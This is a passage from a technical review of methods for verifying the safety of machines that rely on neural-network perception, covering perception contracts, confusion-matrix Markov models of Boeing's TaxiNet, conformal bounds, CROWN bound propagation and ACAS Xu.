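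Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, apply the same shrinking procedure to a different requirement, that the aircraft come within 3.6 metres of its planned path and stay there. They prove this with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling until the aircraft is close enough. They use both simulated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, and find conditions in which the proof works for both sets.

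Shrinking the domain does not improve the network, so an airline that relied on the landing proof would still have to keep its aircraft from landing this way when the sun is in a position the proof does not cover.

### The weakest sufficient requirement

A contract such as "within 10%" is often stricter than necessary. With the original threshold of 36.0 metres, the stop-sign car at 20 m/s only needs its camera to report a distance below 36.0 metres whenever the true distance is below 36.0 metres. At 80 metres, the camera may report any distance. This is the weakest assumption that keeps the car safe, and any camera that violates it can make the car accelerate when it should be braking.

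Păsăreanu and colleagues generate such assumptions automatically for the taxiing aircraft, without using the network or any pictures. They start with a coarse model that divides the aircraft's position and heading into three ranges each (left, centre and right) and lets the controller go straight, turn left or turn right. When the estimates of position and heading are perfect, the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far, which rules out mistakes in the controller itself.

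The analysis then allows the estimate to take any value at every step. An algorithm finds the ways the aircraft can reach an unsafe state and works backwards to the last point where a different estimate could have prevented it. It forbids the estimates that lead to an unsafe state and allows all others. The estimates still allowed define the weakest assumption. A network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

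One of the resulting rules covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees further right. The network may then give any of three answers:

- on the right and pointing right, which is true
- on the right and pointing roughly straight ahead
- near the centre and pointing right

Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, as the aircraft needs to. Boeing's engineers would have had trouble guessing this rule from the words "estimate the position accurately". Păsăreanu and colleagues say their industrial partner uses such rules to help work out requirements for the network. They suggest that developers could also train networks to meet such rules, which may be easier than training for the exact position.

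Even this lenient rule is hard to meet. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often the network confused the ranges on 11,108 pictures. If errors in position and heading are independent, their figures for one version of the network imply that it would give one of the three permitted answers only about 74% of the time. The rule is hard to meet partly because the model is coarse. A single wrong step in the model moves the aircraft a whole range sideways and off the taxiway, whereas a real aircraft 3 metres from the line has more time to recover.

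The aircraft can't check such a rule while taxiing, because it doesn't know its true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generated a second assumption that refers only to the network's sequence of estimates. It has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99, so a simple program can check it. With 101 position ranges instead of three, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and generating the assumption took 82 seconds. The second assumption is also stricter than the first, because it must forbid every sequence that might be unsafe for some true position. The probability that the network breaks the assumption approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though it rises much more slowly for a more accurate network. An aircraft that stopped at every violation would be safe but would rarely finish a long taxi.

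### Correcting estimates while the machine is running

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, but a machine in operation has only the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse. For each estimate, its method finds the set of true states that could have produced that estimate, chooses the riskiest, and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce there.

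For the stop-sign car with a 10% error, an estimate of 39.6 metres could come from any true distance between 36.0 and 44.0 metres. The riskiest is 36.0, so the controller receives that value. This has the same effect as raising the threshold to 39.6 metres, without changing the controller.

Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. They had no formula for the error, so they trained a small Bayesian neural network to supply the set of possible states. Its weights are random, so its output varies slightly from run to run, and the variation shows how uncertain the network is. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather. The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

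| Source of the estimates | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect, from the simulator | 54 |
| Camera and networks | 9 |
| Camera and networks, corrected | 42 |

The 9 scenarios that were safe without correction were all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe, and in the scenarios the car completed, it took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect estimates. This compares well with always driving slowly.

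In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the logs showed that the true state had at some point fallen outside the predicted set, so the guarantee didn't apply. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The results also depended heavily on the controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third, although all three received estimates from the same camera and networks.

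The method's reasoning about risk also has a gap, because it assumes that a command that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the less risky ones. This is true of braking for a car ahead, because braking hard enough for a gap of 10 metres is also safe at 20. It is less clear for steering. If the car might be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the left edge could take it over the right one. No single command is then safe for every state in the set, and the car would need some other response, such as slowing down until its position is clearer.

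### Contracts that are too strict, unproven or incomplete

The backward calculation can produce a contract that no network meets, as it did for the car centred in its lane. Engineers can then lower the speed, redesign the controller, add a sensor or restrict the operating conditions. They can also allow a few violations. Mitra and colleagues describe Pacti, a tool that starts from a minimum probability of meeting the system's requirement and calculates how often the perception component may be wrong.

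Engineers can also improve the network where its errors do the most harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares the effects of equally likely perception failures in different driving situations. At high speed, failures on the open road reduced safety more than failures at junctions, and at low speed the reverse was true. A single accuracy figure for all roads would not show this difference. The paper recommends improving perception on fast open roads first.

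Conformance is a harder problem, because these studies showed it only on samples. The landing theorem assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates did, which leaves roughly 14 violations per landing. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover a typical landing, and one of the 30 flights left the calculated reachable set, though not the boxes. The 30 successes are evidence independent of the theorem, but by the rule of three they show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%.

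Fourteen violations in a row would be more dangerous than 14 scattered over the landing, but the percentage is the same in both cases.

More samples would narrow the statistical gap but would not help if the conditions changed. Li and colleagues say their results hold only while the aircraft meets the same distribution of states and conditions that they sampled from. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about simulators, which supply most of the labelled data and may not match the place where the machine will work. Peper and colleagues add a separate step to test the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the claim that every error is small with a statistical bound that varies with the state.

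A contract can also hold while the machine is in danger, if the chosen state leaves out the hazard. For example, if a child runs into the road, a proof about the stop-sign car's speed and distance remains valid, and so does a contract on the distance to the sign.

A bound on the error in d̂ applies only when the network reports a distance, and a network that overlooks the sign reports none. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) therefore models missed detections separately from measurement noise. An engineer could also treat a missed sign as an estimate of infinite distance, which violates any limit on overestimates. The contract would then forbid even one miss close to the sign, unless the controller stored earlier estimates and subtracted the distance driven since.

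In the Tempe crash, the software tracked the woman throughout but predicted the wrong path for her, so a contract that limited only the error in her measured position might have held the whole time. The contract would also have needed to cover the prediction of where she was going. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites the same crash and argues that existing measures of perception leave out how critical each object is.

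## Replacing the component with a small statistical model

Most networks meet a perception contract only part of the time, and engineers then can't use the contract to determine the risk of an accident. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main weakness of contracts. Engineers can instead measure how often the network gives each wrong answer, replace the camera and network with a statistical model built from those frequencies, and calculate how likely the whole machine is to fail.

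### Counting TaxiNet's answers

Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for Boeing's taxiing aircraft. They sorted its position into five ranges: on the line (within 1.6 metres), near left and near right (1.6 to 4.8 metres), and far left and far right (4.8 to 8 metres). They sorted its heading into three ranges: straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the line's direction), left and right (both about 11.7 to 35 degrees).

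They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and recorded its answers in a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the component gave each answer. This is the matrix for heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
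| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Each percentage is a count divided by the total for its row, so it estimates how likely TaxiNet is to give that answer when the aircraft has that heading. TaxiNet gets 70% of headings right overall. It almost always classifies the heading correctly when the aircraft is pointing left, but misses nearly half the cases in which the aircraft is pointing right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the position of the camera causes this difference.

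A second matrix does the same for position. When the aircraft is on the line, the network places it there 84.2% of the time, to the right 14.8% of the time and to the left 1.0% of the time.

The two matrices have 34 entries in total, however many layers the network has. Building them requires no access to the network's weights, and developers usually make such tables anyway.

### From the table to a Markov chain

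A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The taxiing model has 15 ordinary states, one for each combination of position and heading. It also has two kinds of failure: leaving the taxiway and turning more than 35 degrees from the line.

The controller in this model chooses between three actions:

| Estimated position | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
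|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| On the line | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of the line | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The rules of motion are just as simple. If an aircraft pointing straight turns right, it moves one range to the right and points right. If it then goes straight, it drifts one more range to the right. Turning left from there makes it point straight again, and turning right takes it past 35 degrees.

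Take an aircraft on the line and pointing straight, which should keep going. It turns right if the network places it on the line but pointing left, or places it to the left and pointing left or straight. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability is

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266.

The same calculation gives 0.121 for a left turn and 0.614 for going straight. An aircraft that is exactly where it should be therefore turns unnecessarily 39% of the time.

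Repeating this for every state completes the chain. Păsăreanu and colleagues gave it to PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a chain ever reaches a given state. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second.

### The quickest way off the taxiway

An aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, and nearly all the risk in those moves comes from one sequence:

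| True position | True heading | Wrong action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | Straight | Turns right | 26.6% |
| Near right | Right | Goes straight | 19.9% |
| Far right | Right | Goes straight | 17.2% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.91%. The mirror-image sequence on the left has a probability of about 0.006%, because the network almost never fails to detect that the aircraft is pointing left. The overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show this difference between left and right. To make the aircraft safer, a developer would start by collecting pictures in which it points right.

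The risk grows over a longer taxi. The code that Păsăreanu and colleagues published gives a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway within 29 moves and just over a 25% chance of turning too far.

These figures are far too high to describe a usable aircraft, partly because one wrong action moves the modelled aircraft sideways by a whole range. The model is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting an accident rate.

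### Rejecting pictures the network is likely to misread

One such comparison concerns a check on each picture. Using a separate set of 5,554 pictures, Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompany large errors, meaning more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. They used a decision-tree algorithm to turn these patterns into rules. One rule combines conditions on seven units in the network's first two dense layers, and the network made a large error on all 755 pictures that met it.

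In operation, the aircraft discards any picture that matches a rule and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it enters a safe mode. Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1%) matched no rule. On those, the network got 76% of headings and 66% of positions right, up from 70% and 62%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues rebuilt the matrices from the pictures that passed and ran the chain again:

| Failure | Without the check | With the check |
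|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Turns too far within 29 moves | 25–26% | 13% |

A fairly small gain in accuracy roughly halves most of the risks, because a failure requires several mistakes in a row and the check makes each one less likely.

The model also predicts that the aircraft will hardly ever stop because ten pictures in a row fail the check. If each picture fails independently with probability 0.179, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But the aircraft takes all ten from the same place in the same light, so if one fails because of glare, the next probably will too. Real aircraft would therefore stop much more often than the model predicts, which is inconvenient but safe.

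The same flaw is dangerous in the main calculation. Multiplying the three probabilities on the way off the taxiway assumes that the network's errors on different pictures are independent, which is the first assumption likely to fail on a real taxiway. If one lasting condition, such as low sun, caused all three errors, the sequence could have a probability of up to 17.2% instead of 0.91%.

### Small samples and zeros

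The percentages in the matrices are estimates. The aircraft is at the far right, where a mistake matters most, in 629 pictures, and the network placed it on the line in 151 of them, or 24%. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 27%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to carry this uncertainty through to the result. It takes the counts instead of the percentages and returns a confidence interval for the probability of failure. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and these were narrower for the aircraft with the check. They could not analyze more than three moves within their two-hour limit, so the figures for 29 moves have no intervals.

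To get even that far, they had to remove every transition that never occurred in the data. One of these is the zero in the heading matrix, which is there because the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 pictures. By the rule of three, the true probability of that mistake could still be as high as 0.0014. If the network did make it, the controller would turn an aircraft that already points left even further left, past 35 degrees. For an aircraft near the left of the line, allowing for this possible mistake raises the chance of turning too far on the next move from about 0.004% to 0.09%.

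This hardly changes the total, because the modelled aircraft can fail in many other ways that are more likely. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed this in the one case they could compute both ways. The effect would matter much more for a good network. If every dangerous entry in the matrix were zero, the chain would give a failure probability of zero, but the number of pictures would limit what engineers could claim. Engineers could also try to prove from the network's weights that it never makes a particular mistake.

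Even a complete set of intervals would hold only for the mix of conditions in the 11,108 pictures.

### One matrix for each kind of light

Watson and colleagues split TaxiNet's pictures into bright and dark ones and found that the network gets 91.25% of headings right in the bright pictures and 53.87% in the dark ones. A single matrix for all the pictures had in effect averaged these two very different accuracies.

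The network's errors on dark pictures also follow a pattern. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, the network was correct on 964 bright pictures and classified the aircraft as on the line but pointing left on 44. On dark pictures, it was correct 499 times and made that mistake 621 times, so in the dark the controller keeps steering a correctly positioned aircraft to the right.

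They built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition. For each chain, they calculated the chance of failure within 20 steps from each starting state, and where the aircraft is likely to be after those steps if it has not failed. Engineers can then combine these results to analyze longer stretches of taxiing. The chance of failing over two stretches is the chance of failing in the first, plus the chance of surviving the first and then failing in the second from wherever the aircraft ended up. The preparation took about 80 seconds, after which any sequence of light and dark was quick to evaluate.

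The table gives the highest probability of failure over two stretches, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting in the stated position.

| Light | Starts on the line, pointing straight | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One matrix for all pictures | 30.7% | 39.9% |

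The pooled model overstates the risk in daylight tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. Its figure of 30.7% applies to an aircraft for which the light changes at random from one picture to the next, which does not happen in real taxiing. An operator with separate figures for daylight and darkness could allow the system only in daylight.

Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues use an argument much like the invariant in the stop-sign proof. They look for a condition on the aircraft's starting position with two properties. From any start that meets it, the chance of failing during one stretch is at most ε, whatever the light. And if the aircraft doesn't fail, it meets the condition again at the end. The chance of surviving each stretch is then at least 1 − ε, so over k stretches in any order

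probability of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright stretches alone, they found such a condition with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten stretches to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, they used ε = 0.306, which limits the risk over five stretches to only 84%. The bound is correct but often loose, because it assumes the worst allowed risk in every stretch.

The method also works for conditions other than light. Watson and colleagues modelled a small racing car that senses the walls with a laser scanner, and treated straights, left turns and right turns as separate conditions. The probability of failure was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. In the model, the car never failed on straights, so the rule gives a risk of zero for any number of them. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values because both models are highly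 simplified.

The guarantee depends on someone having listed every condition that matters. Within each condition, the errors must still be independent from one picture to the next. Separating bright pictures from dark ones removes one lasting cause of error, but a dirty lens or worn paint would affect both. Dusk fits neither category because the light fades gradually.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

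Peper and colleagues account for the uncertainty in the counts from the start by recording, for each state, a range of probabilities for every possible estimate instead of a single figure. A model checker then assumes the worst value within each range. It also assumes the worst about where the machine is within its range of positions, an uncertainty that the TaxiNet models ignore.

One test used a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. Its 12-by-12 world was divided into 576 tiles, and 200 position estimates were collected in each. If the model's ranges are right, an agent starting from the far corner succeeds with a probability of at least 69%. The confidence that the ranges are right is 95%.

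Such guarantees can be very conservative. In a related experiment, the guaranteed success rate was only 58%, but the agent reached its target in all 4,000 simulated runs. The guarantee also depends on tile size. In another comparison, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 69.5% for the same agent.

The guarantee holds only in the environment that supplied the data, so Peper and colleagues added a test for new environments. They run the system in the new environment, record its estimates and work out which error probabilities are plausible there. The share of plausible values that fall inside the old ranges is the confidence that the old model still applies. In an unchanged environment, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. It was zero in all ten environments where a large constant error was added to the estimates, and the agent's success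 rate there had fallen to between 2.5% and 51%.

This is useful for detecting large shifts. Peper and colleagues left smaller shifts out of the comparison because they could not tell whether the old model still covered them, but engineers would most like help with those smaller shifts. The confidence is also modest even when nothing has changed. Wider ranges would raise it but lower the guaranteed success rate, because the model checker would have to consider worse cases.

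The confidence figure is the median over all tiles, because the lowest value often reflected a lack of data in one tile. However, the theorem that links this confidence to safety uses the lowest value. With the median, the model could fit badly in up to half the tiles without affecting the result, and for a taxiing aircraft those could be the tiles at the edge of the taxiway.

### Bounds from ranked errors

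Sorting estimates into ranges discards detail, since errors of 1 metre and 3 metres may fall in the same range. Conformal prediction uses the size of the error directly.

Suppose a developer has 999 calibration errors, each from a separate run, and sorts them from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 950th smallest calibration error only if it lands in one of the top 50 places, which has a probability of 5%. The 950th smallest error is therefore a 95% bound on the next run's error. In general, with N errors and an allowed risk of α, the developer takes the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

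This argument assumes only that the old and new errors are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. It does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 999, the true figure usually lies between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

In a closed loop, the bound must hold at every step. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with its own 95% bound. The errors within a run depend on one another, so an engineer can't multiply the probabilities. Adding the failure probabilities is safe, but it gives 100 × 5% = 500%, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 100%. With 99.95% bounds, the sum is 100 × 0.05% = 5%, so all 100 bounds hold together with a probability of at least 95%.

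Those stricter bounds need more data. With 999 runs, each bound would have to be the 1,000th smallest error, which doesn't exist. The developer needs at least 1,999 runs, and even then each bound is the largest error seen at that step. A proof that must allow for such an error at every step may fail to show that the machine is safe.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* reduces the number of bounds by attaching them to states instead of times. The method divides the possible states into a few regions and records each run's largest error in each region. With seven regions, it divides the 5% risk among only seven bounds. An optimiser chooses the region boundaries so that states where the network does badly don't loosen the bounds elsewhere. The method then uses the bounds in a reachable-set calculation.

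The first test was the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from blurred pictures. The width of the reachable set, summed over 90 steps, was 4.36 with seven regions, about a fifth less than the 5.51 given by the older method's best time-based bounds. On 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time with seven regions and 94.2% with the older method. But the calculation with seven regions took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the set was much wider than the older method's.

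The gain was tiny on the other test, a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser readings to take a corner. The total area of its reachable sets fell from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres. The car's guaranteed minimum distance from the walls rose by about a centimetre, to 21 centimetres.

This car always steers as far left or right as it can, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever that sign is uncertain, the calculation has to follow both possibilities, and the number of branches soon grows too quickly to track. Merging similar branches keeps the number manageable but makes the result less precise. With at most 25 branches per step, the calculation finished in 49 hours but guaranteed only 9 centimetres of clearance. With at most 300, it took 212 hours and guaranteed the full 21 centimetres.

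In both cases the guarantee is that a new run stays inside the calculated set with a probability of at least 95%. Unlike the Markov chains, this guarantee allows errors within a run to depend on one another in any way, because each data point is a whole run. This is an advantage when the errors share a cause, such as a patch of glare that affects a hundred pictures.

The assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs can easily fail. The mountain car's network had not trained on blurred pictures, but the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment didn't test a change after calibration. Retuning the controller would also break the guarantee, and engineers would have to collect the runs again.

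### When the motion is unknown too

So far the equations of motion have been known and only the perception has been a black box. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) considers a machine whose equations of motion are unknown. The available data are recordings of the machine's state, the action it took and a noisy measurement of its next state.

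A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a smooth curve through measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, small near the data and larger further away. If f(x) is the true next state, μ(x) the prediction and σ(x) its uncertainty, then

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

for every x in the region at once, with a chosen probability. The factor β depends on the noise, the amount of data and how irregular f is allowed to be. Skovbekk and colleagues object that many earlier studies guessed the constants in β, which strictly speaking voids the guarantee. They derive upper limits for them instead.

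The method then divides the states into cells and predicts where the machine will move from each one. Suppose the predicted next positions from one cell lie between 10 and 12 metres, and another cell covers 8 to 14 metres. The prediction can be wrong by up to 2 metres and the machine will still land in the second cell. If the error stays below 2 metres with a probability of at least 97%, the machine moves to that cell with a probability of at least 97%. If the predicted positions lie across the border between two cells, the method gives only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of moving to either cell.

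The result is a model with probability intervals, like the one Peper and colleagues use. A model checker sorts the starting cells into those from which the machine is sure to meet its requirement, those from which it is sure not to, and those for which the checker can't decide. More data and smaller cells reduce the undecided part, but the calculation takes longer.

This method wouldn't help much with TaxiNet because it needs a direct measurement of every quantity in the state, and a camera image doesn't provide that. It suits a machine with good sensors and a black box in its drive or flight control. Its most fragile assumption is the limit on how irregular the motion can be. A car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice can suddenly respond very differently to the same command, and a smooth curve fitted to data from the dry road wouldn't predict the change.

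### Keeping the pictures

All the perception models above discard the images and keep only the errors. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* replaces only the camera with a learned model that generates images, and keeps the real network in the loop. For each group of starting states, a search tries many combinations of states and surroundings to find a failure. To prove that no failure exists, the verifier bounds the images the learned model can produce, then the controller's possible responses to them, and then the resulting states.

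Such a proof requires a learned model of the camera that can produce every image the real camera might, and a way to compute a network's outputs for a whole set of images at once. It no longer requires errors to be independent.

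## Computing bounds from the network itself

Engineers can include the real network in a safety proof if they know its weights and can describe every input it may receive. They use bound propagation, which passes the set of possible inputs through the network's layers to compute a range that contains every possible output. The range depends on the weights and the set of inputs, not on a sample of test images.

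### A network with two units

Each unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

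For x = 0.3 the two terms are 0.3 and 0, and for x = −0.3 they are 0 and 0.3. The output is the distance of x from zero, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, records only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Here each of the two units lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation gives [0, 2] for their sum. That range is correct but too wide, because an output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1. The calculation includes 2 because it doesn't record that both units receive the same x.

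Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second is always 0. Both halves give [0, 1], which is the true range.

Suppose the safety requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The range [0, 1] proves it, because a computed range always contains the true one. The range [0, 2] leaves the question open, because the computed range may be wider than the true one. Showing a violation requires finding an input that breaks the requirement.

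An algorithm called CROWN avoids some of this splitting by keeping track of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and CROWN obtains the exact upper limit without splitting. In larger networks, the lines usually give somewhat loose bounds, and *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) notes that the bounds loosen as the input range grows. Most verifiers therefore split the input range into pieces and use lines to bound the output on each one.

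An exact answer can take a very long time to compute. Every ReLU whose input may be positive or negative has two cases to consider, so 300 such units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) reports that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

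### Steering through fog, night and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN on networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. Besides the parameter that blends clear images with foggy ones, they made similar parameters for night and low sun.

The experiments used two roads in CARLA, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. Each road had one network trained only in clear weather and another trained in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one, kept the networks small. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. They only steer, while a conventional controller holds the car at 20 miles per hour.

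The networks must keep their steering error within 0.84 degrees for the car to stay within the lane margin of 0.668 metres. In the drift formula behind this limit, a constant steering error turns the car away from the lane at a constant rate, so its sideways speed grows in proportion to time and its drift in proportion to time squared. Ghalan and colleagues set T, the time the error lasts, to 1.85 seconds. The networks output steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance in their units is 0.84/70, or 0.0120.

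For the arterial road, Ghalan and colleagues chose 133 places along the lap. At each place, they used CROWN to bound how far the network's steering could deviate from its clear-weather output as the dial went from 0 to 1. They split the dial's range into 16 pieces and took the worst result. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. They then averaged the deviations over the lap and certified the network if the average could not exceed 0.0120.

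The dial could have a different setting at each place, so even with ten settings per place, there would be 10¹³³ combinations to test. The calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving a single case in the simulator.

The table compares the verdicts with what happened when the networks drove at full fog, full night and full low sun.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
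|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear weather | Kept its lane, certified | Left its lane, not certified | Left its lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained in all conditions | Kept its lane, certified | Kept its lane, certified | Kept its lane, certified |
| Arterial, trained in clear weather | Left its lane, not certified | Left its lane, not certified | Left its lane, not certified |
| Arterial, trained in all conditions | Kept its lane, not certified | Kept its lane, not certified | Kept its lane, certified |

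The verdict matched the drive in ten of the twelve cases, and the two mismatches were on the cautious side. The highway results are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose the averaging test and fitted T on that road. They had first tested the single worst picture, but that test rejected networks that drove well. However, the highway verdicts stay the same across a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. On the arterial road, where they reused the test unchanged, four of the six verdicts matched.

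### A failure at fog strength 0.41

The arterial network trained in clear weather unexpectedly had a larger steering deviation in partial fog than in full fog. Its average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance at full fog and 1.01 times the tolerance with the dial at 0.41, so an engineer who checked only clear weather and full fog would have approved it. The gap was larger in low sun, where the deviation was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a dial setting of 0.60. This network left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

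Ghalan and colleagues argue that the intermediate settings explain those failures. But the car drove those laps in full fog and full low sun, so its steering at 0.41 or 0.60 can't have taken it off the road. More likely, the averaging test missed a problem at full strength, and the search between the settings rejected the network for a different reason. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate settings to see whether the network fails there. The fog result is also very close to the limit. If T were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the deviation at 0.41 would be within the tolerance.

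The averaging test can miss a failure because the places are 1.6 seconds apart and an error equal to the tolerance uses up the whole margin in 1.85 seconds. Such an error would affect only one or two of the 133 places and hardly change the average, so a certified network could still run wide in one bend.

The same network, the arterial one trained in all conditions, drove cleanly without a certificate both in fog and at night. No single dial setting for the whole road pushed its average deviation over the tolerance, but settings that varied from place to place raised it to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found the actual settings that do this, so a more precise verifier would also reject the network. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to vary in exactly the pattern that pushes the car the same way everywhere. Engineers could exclude such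 patterns by limiting how quickly the fog setting may change along the road.

The same network received a certificate for low sun, although it drifted 0.668 metres in that condition and used the entire margin. It received no certificate for night, when it drifted only 0.30 metres. The bound measures how much a condition changes the steering, and this network already drifted 0.40 metres in clear weather. A certificate must therefore be accompanied by evidence that the network drives well in clear weather.

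The study has other limits. It used only one simulator, its intermediate pictures are blends, and its networks are far smaller than those in commercial cars. The arterial network may also have done well by luck. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more in the same way and tested them over 83 laps against a stricter standard, and none passed.

### ACAS Xu

A bound on one steering command doesn't determine where the car will be after a hundred commands. Researchers faced this problem early with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for many encounters and stored it in a large table. To save memory, they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and receives five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear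 of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Because these networks take five physical quantities as inputs instead of pixels, engineers can write down the set of inputs directly. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used their solver Reluplex to prove properties of the networks. Tran and Xiang say many later studies adopted them as a benchmark. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

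Some of the original proofs took days, and some never finished. Verifiers still compete on the same ten properties, which give 186 problems, but now have 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

These properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Suppose the networks advise a left turn, then a right turn, then a left turn again. They satisfy the property that forbids advising "clear of conflict", but the aircraft flies almost straight at another aircraft.

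Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the closed loop in 2022 by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They still found encounters in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice collided. The result shows that an aircraft can be unsafe even when engineers have proved many sensible properties of its network. It doesn't show that a later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks came from an early prototype.

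### Reachable sets

To verify the closed loop, a verifier computes the reachable set, as in the landing proof. It starts with a range of positions and speeds, bounds the commands the network could give in that range, and uses the equations of motion to bound the next states. It then repeats the calculation from those states. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

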